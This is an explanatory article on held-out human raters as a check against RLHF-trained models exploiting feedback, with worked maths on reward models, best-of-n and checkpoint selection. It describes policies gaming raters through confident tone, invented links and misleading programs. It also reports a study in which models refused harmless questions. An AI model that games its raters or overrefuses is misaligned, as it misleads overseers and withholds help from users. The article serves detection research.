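# Held-out human raters as a check on the exploitation of feedback

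## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to hold raters out

Held-out human raters are people who judge an AI model's outputs but had no part in its training. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's ratings, which can make a model better at earning high ratings without making it better at its task. Held-out raters are a proposed check for this problem, adapted from the standard machine learning practice of testing a model on data that wasn't used to train it. But people differ from data, so it isn't obvious how much of the idea still applies.

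### One round of training on human feedback

The standard method for training a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models.

Training a model on human ratings starts with people comparing outputs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply gives the reason, that air scatters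 short wavelengths more than long ones, and the other states only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

People are too slow and expensive to judge every output that training produces, so developers next train a reward model, a model that predicts which output raters would prefer. It gives each output a single number $r$, and the difference between two numbers translates into a probability:

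$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose each about half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The next step trains the policy, the model that developers want to improve. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score higher. Nobody reads most of these replies. Bai and colleagues ran this step on about half a million prompts, most of them written by a language model.

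The reward model is only reliable on outputs somewhat like the ones people compared, so developers often charge the policy for moving away from its starting point:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$, which is zero if nothing has changed. To estimate it, one samples replies from the trained policy and averages their log-probability under that policy minus their log-probability under the starting one. The penalty is $\lambda$ times this divergence. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than a tenth of a point (a tenth would move a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%). They suspected they could have done without it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026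 recipes for tool-using agents omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Part of the reason is that much training now uses rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to game than a model of human taste.

There is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, which involves no further training at all. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers like it because the distance it moves from the starting policy has an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use:

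$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 16 gives a divergence of about 1.8, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only about 10. Reinforcement learning usually produces a much larger divergence.

Some of the feedback called "human" now comes from AI models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

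### Three scores

At least three easily confused numbers can describe how well the finished policy performs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. The training score is what the reward model, or its substitute, assigns to an output. The human rating is what people give the output when asked to judge it. True quality is what the rating is supposed to measure, such as whether an answer is correct.

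In their programming task, for example, a program earned the training score if it passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark. Human evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as actually correct only if it passed every test, of which there were 34 on average. The training score's correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one human's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human verdicts and actual correctness (0.49). Training against such a score pushes a policy towards programs that evaluators accept, and towards correct programs only to the extent that evaluators can recognize them.

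Exploitation of feedback means raising the rating without raising true quality. Suppose a model hedges a lot when it answers health questions. It gets 70 in 100 right, and raters approve 65. After training, it no longer hedges and raters approve 80, but it still gets 70 right. These numbers are invented, but Lambert's list of standard examples includes wordy, confident answers that score well without helping more. Exploitation of feedback is one form of reward hacking, which the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective through its "omissions or artifacts" instead of improving the intended outcome.

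Real training runs are rarely this simple, because real improvement and exploitation can raise the same score together, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Often the improvement comes first. Researchers call it overoptimization when training goes so far that the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The training raters, the people whose judgments shaped the model, would reject such output at a glance. Someone has to look at the output to catch the exploit, but that person can be one of the training raters. Fresh raters help only when the training raters approve of something they shouldn't.

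### Borrowing from machine learning

Overfitting is the classic reason a model looks better than it is. The model learns accidental patterns in its training examples, so it keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones. The usual defence is to divide the data. Engineers fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to guide choices along the way, and leave a test set untouched until the end.

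Three other tools build on this. Early stopping ends training when the validation score stops improving. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part to test on. Engineers can also combine the scores of several models, called an ensemble, in the hope that the models' separate mistakes partly cancel.

The human counterpart of a validation set is a pool of raters that shares no member with the training raters and judges the policy at intervals. The counterpart of a test set is a third pool that sees only the finished model, since developers will have made decisions based on the validation pool's ratings.

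Early stopping becomes a rule to halt when fresh raters cease to see gains, whatever the reward model's score is doing. The choice of signal matters here. In the first stage of InstructGPT's training, where the model imitates human-written answers, Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting on the validation data after a single pass, yet further passes still raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings. A developer who stopped on the validation loss would have stopped too early for the raters. (The KL penalty can do a similar job without asking anyone. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup it had much the same effect as early stopping.)

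Cross-validation over people means holding out each group of raters in turn. Ouyang and colleagues did this for reward models, with five groups of raters. Doing it for the policy as well would take much more compute, because all of the reinforcement learning would have to be run five times.

A panel is the counterpart of an ensemble. Several raters judge each output, or several reward models learn from different raters, and the developer combines their scores. If the developer trains on the combined score, the panel's members are training raters, however many there are, and the panel isn't a held-out check.

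### Prompts, comparisons, raters

"Held-out human evaluation" can mean quite different things, depending on what the developer held out.

One option is to hold out prompts. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by customer, so that no customer's requests appeared in both training and test data, but their own labelers rated the answers in the main evaluation. This is a good test of whether the model can handle new requests, but it doesn't test the labelers, because someone who trusts a confident tone on the training prompts will trust it on the test prompts too.

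Another method is to hold out comparisons. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. If the split is random, this does not hold out raters, because both reward models learn from the same people. When the team chose its preferred workers, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Under a random split, even a worker with only ten comparisons has about a 1 in 500 chance of having them all land in one half, and for a worker with thousands the chance is practically zero.

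Two reward models trained on separate halves of the same data can learn the same rater errors. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The workers mostly weren't checking the links, although doing so takes seconds. A preference for links, working or not, would then appear in both halves of the data, and the second reward model would also give a policy credit for inventing them. The team warned more generally that the experiments were inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in correlated ways.

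*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) sets the rule that linked rows of data should be split by whatever links them, never by individual row. Its list of linking units includes prompts, courts, companies and magazines. It doesn't include raters, but the same reasoning applies to them because judgments by one person are linked by that person.

The remaining option is to hold out the raters themselves. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) split three datasets of language questions by annotator. They compared a model's accuracy on a random held-out portion with its accuracy on questions by annotators absent from training. In the smallest dataset, where 84 people had written about 5,500 questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of unseen annotators. In the largest, with 380 annotators and 400,000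 examples, no drop exceeded about 5 points, and accuracy was slightly higher for some groups.

Perhaps the unseen annotators simply wrote harder questions? To find out, the team moved a small share of a prolific annotator's questions into the training set. In the two smaller datasets accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions jumped by 10 to 20 points, which is hard to explain by difficulty. Geva and colleagues concluded that test annotators should be different people from training annotators. I would be wrong to read the 23 points as a forecast for RLHF, however

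: these annotators wrote the questions, and free writing probably carries more of a person's habits than a choice between two replies does.

Judgments do vary between rater pools. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found large disagreement between annotator pools on individual items, which are what a reward model learns from. The pools still ranked six models identically, but Jha warns against taking comfort from this, estimating that with twenty models the same amount of disagreement would almost certainly change the ranking.

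*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, holds annotators out only partially. It divides the annotators of each text into two groups, estimates the best achievable score from one group and tests against the other. This prevents the inflated result that could come from using the same noisy judgments for both steps. But the groups are chosen separately for each text, so the same annotator, with the same habits, can end up in both. To isolate habits, a developer has to hold out all of a person's ratings, and preferably use new prompts as well.

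### A fit to whom?

Holding a rater out entirely helps only if the weakness the model exploits is specific to the rater, or at least the pool of raters, whose feedback trained it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write that models "overfit to the reward function" and exploit its peculiarities, which implies that a second, independent judge should notice. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, rejects the comparison with overfitting. In overfitting, training and test scores measure the same task on different data, whereas an over-optimized model really has improved at what the score measures, even on new examples, but the score measures the wrong thing. If that is the problem, a second judge with the same blind spot won't help.

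In the health example, the result of the check depends on whether held-out raters share the training raters' liking for a sure tone. Training raters approved 65 answers before training and 80 after, a gain of 15. Suppose the liking was peculiar to their pool, and held-out raters move only from 65 to 68. The transfer ratio is the gain that held-out raters measure divided by the gain that training raters (or their reward model) measure. Here it is 3/15, or 0.2, so the developer knows something is wrong. Now suppose nearly everyone trusts a sure tone. Held-out raters also move from 65 to 80, and the transfer ratio is a perfect 1 even though the model still gets 70 answers right.

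Human raters plausibly have both individual and shared weaknesses. The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, lists reasons why people introduce systematic error into training signals, including "idiosyncratic priors", which differ from person to person, and limited attention, which affects everyone. When a model learns to exploit feedback, does it mostly exploit the weaknesses of particular raters, or those that all raters share?

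## Theory: which errors fresh raters can reveal

The answer depends on what goes into a rating, so it helps to split one into parts. Take a single prompt and all the replies a policy might write to it. The rating that rater $i$ from pool $g$ gives to reply $y$ is

$$R_{gi}(y) = Q(y) + S(y) + P_g(y) + N_{gi}(y)$$

$Q$ is true quality. $S$ is shared error, the amount by which nearly everyone overrates or underrates this reply, perhaps because it sounds confident. $P_g$ is pool-specific error, a mistake or taste that members of one pool share and other pools lack. The crowdworkers' liking for web links they hadn't clicked would belong here if other raters do click them. $N$ is individual noise, error specific to one judgment, such as a misread line, a bad mood, or a quirk that the rest of the pool doesn't have.

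Each part is measured relative to its average over the untrained policy's replies. Strictness that a rater applies equally to all replies therefore drops out of the model, which is fine because it can't change which reply wins. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses nearly the same split for panels of AI judges, but merges the last two parts.

### Who counts as an acceptable rater

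Psychologists have used models like this for decades, because the mark on an exam essay also depends on who marked it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first article on what they called generalizability theory in 1963. In 1972, Cronbach's group described the ideal score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations" and named it the universe score (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, *Generalizability Theory*, 1981). They avoided the term "true score" because different people will accept different observations.

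For a model's reply, the universe score is the average rating over every rater the developer would accept. That average is $Q + S$, because individual noise and the pools' separate tastes cancel but a mistake that every rater makes does not. Generalizability theory describes how well a score carries over to other raters, and a score can carry over perfectly and still be wrong.

Whether pool-specific error counts as error also depends on which raters are considered acceptable. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1992, illustrates the principle with invented essay marks. The variance between writers is 0.25. Writers doing better on some prompts than others adds 0.15, raters ranking the writers differently adds 0.04, and the remaining variance is 0.12. Suppose each writer answers three prompts and two raters mark everything. If the three prompts stand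 for many possible prompts, the marks rank writers with a reliability of 0.74 (out of 1). If only those three prompts matter, the same marks have a reliability of 0.88, because being good at those particular prompts is now part of what the test measures.

If we apply the same arithmetic to the raters and treat those two people as the only ones who matter, the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.79. A developer who treats the training raters' taste as the standard is doing this. $P_g$ becomes part of the target, and a held-out rater who disagrees is outside the universe of raters. That can be reasonable, since a company may want its own guidelines followed, but the developer then can't conclude anything about other people. If the developer fixes both the prompts and the raters, measurement error is zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

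The size of each part is hard to guess in practice. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers talked to 20 disaster survivors and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance was 1.84 for real differences between survivors, 1.82 for the interviewers' inconsistency about particular survivors, and 0.27 for the raters' inconsistency. Shavelson and Webb call such variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory because they are unstable at the usual sample sizes. An estimate of pool-specific error from only two pools would be very rough.

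### What selection does to each part

Errors in ratings do limited damage until someone picks replies because their ratings are high. Decision analysts call the resulting problem the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that much, even though no single estimate was biased.

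If the options really differ, the disappointment is smaller, because the option chosen is often truly the best, but it shrinks fairly slowly. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, not 0.22 as first published.

Best-of-n is the same procedure with replies as the options. To work out what it does to each part of the rating, suppose that the four parts are independent and normally distributed, and that their variances add up to $\sigma^2$. If all we know about a reply is that its rating is $r$ points above average, our best guess at its true quality is

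$$E[Q \mid R = r] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma^2}\, r$$

and the same formula holds for the other three parts, each with its own variance on top. The intuition is that a part which varies a lot is more likely to be the reason for a high rating. Best-of-n looks at nothing except $R$, and the winning rating is on average $m_n \sigma$ above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Each part therefore rises by its share of the variance times $m_n \sigma$.

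In an illustrative example, the variances are 0.4 for true quality, 0.2 for shared error, 0.1 for pool-specific error and 0.3 for individual noise, so $\sigma = 1$. The developer draws 100 replies and keeps the one that a training rater scores highest. The expected maximum of 100 draws is about 2.51.

| Part of the rating | Variance | Average rise | Do fresh raters see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.4 | 1.00 | Yes |
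| Shared error | 0.2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Pool-specific error | 0.1 | 0.25 | No |
| Individual noise | 0.3 | 0.75 | No |
| Total, before rounding | 1.0 | 2.51 | 1.51 |

Training raters report a gain of 2.51. Fresh raters have tastes and bad moods of their own, but nobody selected the replies for pleasing *them*, so these average out to zero over many prompts. They report 1.51. The transfer ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{0.4 + 0.2}{1.0} = 60\%$$

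True quality has risen by only 1.00, so a third of the gain that transferred is still false.

It would be easy to read too much into the missing 40%. Suppose another member of the *training* pool had rated the winning replies. That person shares the pool's tastes but not the first rater's noise, and would report a gain of 1.76. Most of the fall from 2.51 to 1.51 shows up as soon as anyone takes a second look, and only the last 0.25 requires people from outside the pool. A developer who wants to know whether the policy is exploiting this pool in particular should have both pools rate the final outputs. (Averaging several training raters per reply shrinks the noise beforehand but leaves the shared error alone.)

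The same precaution helps when the policy is trained on a reward model fitted to the raters' judgments. A reward model learns from thousands of judgments, so much of the individual noise averages out, but it adds mistakes that no human makes. These mistakes also lower the transfer ratio if the developer uses the reward model's score as the denominator. Fresh ratings from the training pool show how much of the drop comes from the reward model and how much from the raters.

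Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same shares. The ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the training score and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the resulting gain on any second scorer $r'$ is a covariance, measured on the starting policy's replies:

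$$\text{gain on } r' = \text{Cov}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{E[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right)$$

If the scores are jointly normal, this simplifies to $\text{Cov}(r', r)/\lambda$. In the example, the training score gains $1.0/\lambda$ and the fresh raters' score gains $0.6/\lambda$, again 60% as much.

A developer could therefore forecast the transfer ratio before training. Both pools would rate a sample of the starting policy's replies, and the developer would fit a line that predicts held-out ratings from training scores within each prompt. The slope is the forecast. If the ratio after training is much lower, optimization has probably led the policy to produce replies that the normal model doesn't describe.

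The developer could also try to correct for the curse statistically. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the average. In the example, the right correction would multiply the winning rating by 0.4, the share of the variance that comes from true quality. But to know that share, the developer would need to tell true quality from shared error.

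### Why agreement can't settle it

Ratings alone can't provide that. Afrin and Shihab prove it in two lines. Take any quantity $h(y)$ that differs from reply to reply, add it to true quality, and subtract it from every rater's error:

$$Q' = Q + h, \qquad S' = S - h$$

The two changes cancel, so every rating is the same as before. Anything calculated from the ratings is also the same, including averages, correlations and the amount of disagreement.

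In the example, let $h$ be the shared error. Two worlds are then possible. In the first, quality has a variance of 0.4, and raters share an error with a variance of 0.2. In the second, there is no shared error, and raters all respond to quality, which has a variance of 0.6. Fresh raters report a gain of 1.51 in both worlds, but true quality rises by 1.00 in the first and 1.51 in the second. Recruiting more pools of raters wouldn't help distinguish the two worlds, since each pool would give the same ratings in both.

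Disagreement is no better as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement on a panel depends only on the errors that judges don't share. If one training rater and one fresh rater from the example form a panel, the gap between their scores depends on pool-specific error and noise, and would be the same if the shared error were ten times as large. A panel's average may therefore be reliable despite frequent disagreement, or wrong despite close agreement. Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on AI judges, with no human evaluation, but the algebra applies to any scorer.

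Telling real improvement apart from errors that fresh raters share with the original raters requires either an assumption about the structure of the errors or an anchor, meaning a measurement of true quality that doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. Running a program's full test suite is an anchor, and so is clicking on the links in a response. If raters approve more programs after training but no more programs pass the tests, the increase in approval comes from shared error.

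Most anchors are noisy, and Afrin and Shihab point out that an anchor's errors look exactly like an error that all the raters share. If the developer estimates each rater's error by subtracting the anchor from the rating, an anchor that is a point too low makes every rater appear a point too generous. In the example, an anchor whose errors have a variance of 0.1 would lead the developer to estimate the shared error's variance at 0.3 when it is really 0.2.

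Two anchors can fix this. The developer computes the raters' common error twice, once against each anchor, and takes the covariance of the two results:

$$\text{Cov}(S - \eta_1,\; S - \eta_2) = \sigma_S^2$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the anchors' errors. If they are independent of each other and of the raters' errors, they drop out and the answer is the correct 0.2. Afrin and Shihab consider this independence most believable when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

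The estimate depends heavily on the independence condition. Suppose both anchors are human experts who share half of the raters' weakness for a confident tone. Half of the shared error then cancels in each subtraction, and the estimate is 0.05, a quarter of the true value. If the experts share all of the weakness, the estimate is zero. Another pool of people is therefore a poor anchor, however carefully the developer keeps them away from training.

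Good pairs of anchors also seem hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank replies in opposite orders. The two-anchor formula worked well on simulated data. Afrin and Shihab also used it to compute a guaranteed limit on the error for real maths problems, with exact answers as one anchor, but with 80 pairs of replies the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a tight limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

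A developer who only wants to know whether quality rose needs just one anchor. It can be noisy, provided that its errors are unrelated to what the training raters like, because those errors then average out over many replies. The second anchor is for estimating how large the shared error is, for instance to predict the effect of harder optimization.

### Heavy tails and unlucky dependence

The normal model optimistically implies that the transfer ratio doesn't depend on $n$ and that true quality always rises as $n$ grows. Best-of-10,000, for example, would raise the training rating by about 3.85 and quality by about 1.54. Overoptimization never happens in this model, but Gao and colleagues found a lot of it in experiments, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail in practice.

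The assumption of normality is one candidate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true quality and a heavy-tailed error, meaning an error that takes extreme values much more often than a normal one, as stock returns do. If quality is light-tailed, an extremely high score is almost always due to one extremely large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the developer demands higher and higher scores, the average true quality of the replies that qualify falls back to its level before selection, and the error accounts for the whole gain in score. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

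A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Suppose a policy behaves normally 999 times in 1,000 and once writes a reply that the reward model scores at 1,000. Its average score rises by about 1, though its behaviour hardly changes. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the starting policy already produces such replies often enough that making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while having no more true quality than the starting policy.

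Whether fresh raters can reveal this depends on which error has the heavy tail. If it's the reward model's error, or the training pool's, fresh raters don't share it, so the transfer ratio drops towards zero as optimization continues and the check works very well. If it's an error that fresh raters share with the training raters, they are just as impressed as the training raters were. The transfer ratio then climbs towards 100%, the check's best result, while the true gain shrinks to nothing.

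The second case may be less likely. People usually rate on a short scale or choose between two replies, so no single human judgment can be off by a thousand points. Reward models' scores often have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and 16,000 replies by a chat model with one of them. They also searched for strings that would score especially high. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. This is reassuring about those two models, though the team could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

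If tails are light, then why does overoptimization happen? Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the quality aren't independent. They give an example in which quality is normal with a variance of 1, and the error is zero on average at every level of quality. The only catch is that all the error sits on middling replies, those within one point of average, where its variance is 4. Very good and very bad replies get exactly the score they deserve. That sounds harmless, but a middling reply with a lucky error reaches a very high score far more often than an excellent reply does on merit. However hard the developer selects, the chosen replies end up no better than the top of the middling range. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. It works out as 1, since among middling replies the better ones have a head start, but in either case it stops there.)

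Human raters could similarly recognise a correct short answer and an obviously terrible one, but have the most trouble with long, plausible answers in between. Fresh raters would notice that quality had stalled if they made different errors on those answers than the original raters, but not if they made the same ones.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on ordinary replies, but a good result there guarantees little. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 999 replies in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by a full point, which puts that reply above all the others. The model's mean squared error is 0.001. With best-of-100, there is a 10% chance that the batch contains an overrated reply, in which case one is selected. The chance rises to 63% with best-of-1,000 and to over 99% with best-of-5,000.

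Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into theorems. They measure regret, the amount by which a method's replies fall short of those of a good comparison policy in true quality. With $\varepsilon^2$ as the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's replies, they show that there are cases where the regret of best-of-N is at least about

$$\sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

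ignoring constants and logarithms. Drawing more replies helps at first, since the batch is more likely to contain a good one, and later hurts, since it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues saw this on grade-school maths problems, where accuracy rose and then fell with N while the reward model's score stayed high. They warn that it may be impossible to know where the turning point lies, especially for an individual prompt. They also designed a more cautious selection rule that doesn't deteriorate as N grows, but no method can avoid the problem entirely, because the reward model's errors limit what anyone can learn from its scores.

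Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward model is at most a constant times the model's average error. This is compatible with the previous result, though it sounds like the opposite, because the constant depends on the KL penalty. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates one reply in 1,000. If we assume for simplicity that all other replies have equal scores, the ideal policy gives the overrated replies a probability of about 0.3% with $\lambda = 1$ and 96% with $\lambda = 0.1$, even though the reward model and its average error are the same in both cases.

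Benchmarks for reward models have a related problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with top scores on its benchmark often failed to improve a policy in reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models. Performance also dropped significantly when the two had been trained on different mixes of prompts.

For the same reason, fresh raters should judge the trained policy's own replies. If held-out raters agree with the reward model about the starting policy's replies, that only confirms that the average error is low, which was not in question. The forecast from the starting policy's replies has the same weakness, because a modest sample may contain none of the replies that optimization will later find.

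### Overfitting or a flawed target

Wolf and colleagues call overoptimization a kind of overfitting, while Lambert attributes it to the score itself. Once the rating is split into parts, we can say when each description fits.

Individual noise is the clearest case of overfitting. If a reply won because one rater was in a good mood, that advantage would not recur, even with the same rater. Reward model errors on unfamiliar replies are also failures of generalization, but by the reward model itself.

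Errors that raters share fit Lambert's description. A policy that has learned to sound confident will also please new raters on new prompts, so the learned behavior does generalize.

The two sides mean different things by failure when they discuss pool-specific error. A policy that learns one pool's tastes has learned its target accurately, and those raters will keep approving of it on new prompts. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the developer was trying to please that pool or people in general, but fresh raters can detect it either way.

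*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example that uses reward models in place of human raters. The researchers trained policies to be both helpful and harmless, then scored them with reward models that weren't used in training. When the training put heavy weight on harmlessness, the policies refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them. The policies hadn't overfitted in Lambert's sense, since the training score did reward refusing. The held-out model still exposed the training model's flaw because it didn't share that flaw.

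The prompts mattered as much as the scorer, however. When the researchers ran the same comparison on a second dataset, whose prompts really are harmful and should be refused, the problem didn't arise. A developer who tested only on those prompts would have missed the habit of refusing everything, no matter how independent the held-out scorer was.

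## Theory: how many held-out raters are needed and how often they can be asked

A developer who has paid for held-out ratings will want to act on them. The obvious way is to add them to the training data, but that turns the held-out raters into training raters. The developer can instead leave training alone and use the ratings only to decide which models to keep. This can have very different results from training on the ratings, though it may seem like a weaker form of the same pressure.

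### Training on a test and selecting with it

Suppose one in ten of a developer's ideas for training a model produces a good model, meaning one whose higher ratings reflect higher true quality. Held-out raters approve 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones. The developer picks ideas at random and trains a model from each, discarding those the raters reject, until the raters approve one. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

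Suppose the developer trains on the raters' approval instead. If a bad model needs only a small change to get that approval, such as a more confident tone, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass, and the chance that the model is good may still be 10%. Rejecting and redrawing avoids this because it does not push bad models towards versions that raters wrongly approve.

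Bayes' rule separates the two things that matter:

$$\text{odds}(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \text{odds}(\text{good})$$

In the example, good models are 9 times as likely to pass as bad ones, which turns odds of 1:9 into even odds. Selection achieves very little when the test is weaker and fewer models are good. If one model in 100 is good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

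A second pool of raters, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would raise the 50% to 90%. But independence is hard to get with human raters, because nearly everyone makes some of the same errors. If the second pool wrongly approves the same bad models as the first, the figure stays at 50%.

The example also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails on its own, but the same few people think of the ideas, and the training runs use much the same data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. The developer can still redraw until a model passes, and one eventually will, but the chance that it's good is then 10%, the same as before the test. That chance depends on how many models failed first. It is 50% for a model that passes at the first attempt, 10% after one rejection, and about 1% after two. So a developer who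 announces that a model passed should also say how many failed before it.

Developers also don't draw their ideas at random. They read the rejected model's replies, guess what the raters disliked and change the next run, which can fix the flaw or only hide it. Selection becomes more like training as developers learn more from each failed test.

Sometimes it is better to train on the held-out raters' judgments than to save them for testing. Doing so worsens the ratio in Bayes' rule, but it can improve the odds that a model is good before it is tested. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer should do it, even if the raters were useless as a test afterwards. Raters who click on web links are a plausible case. Training on their choices should teach a model not to invent links, which is better than repeatedly finding that it does. The developer would then need other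 raters to check whether the training had worked. Cost is another reason to train on the judgments. Only 18 in 100 models pass in the example, so the developer should expect to pay for five or six training runs to get one that does, and few developers can afford that with a large model.

### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

More often, a developer chooses among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. The optimizer's curse then applies to whole models instead of replies. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting policy, and raters make 400 independent comparisons of each one with that policy. Every true win rate is 50%, but each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent across checkpoints, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 54.7%.

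Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on this kind of inflation:

$$\text{inflation} \le \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent judgments behind each score. The spread of a single judgment, $\sigma$, is at most 0.5 if each judgment is a win or a loss. $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the measured scores, roughly how much the choice depended on noise. With $k$ candidates it can't exceed $\ln k$, so choosing the best of $k$ checkpoints inflates the win rate by at most

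$$0.5 \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln k}{n}}$$

For 20 checkpoints and 400 comparisons, that is 6 percentage points.

The inflation is smaller when one checkpoint is clearly the best, because noise then rarely decides the outcome. If the same checkpoint would win in 90% of repetitions with new raters, the limit falls to 2.8 points. It falls to zero if the choice doesn't depend on the raters' scores. A developer can therefore avoid the bias by picking a checkpoint by the reward model's score and only then asking fresh raters about it. Russo and Zou also suggest adding some randomness to the choice. Picking at random from the top five checkpoints lowers the limit from 6.1 to 4.2 points, but the developer will sometimes keep a worse checkpoint.

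The same mathematics shows that selection can exploit rating errors much less than training can. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in reward if rewards are normally distributed. They trace the square root back to Russo and Zou. Their proof also applies to errors in the ratings. Choosing among 20 checkpoints gives a $K$ of at most $\ln 20$, or 3, which limits the gain to 2.4 standard deviations. At a divergence of 100, the upper end of what Bai and colleagues typically saw in reinforcement learning, the limit is 14. The standard deviation is also much larger for training, which can exploit errors about individual replies, while selection can exploit only the noise in an average of 400 judgments.

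### Asking the same raters again

The analysis so far assumes that the 20 checkpoints existed before anyone asked the raters. Reuse is adaptive when earlier answers influence what the developer tries next, and adaptive reuse can do far more damage.

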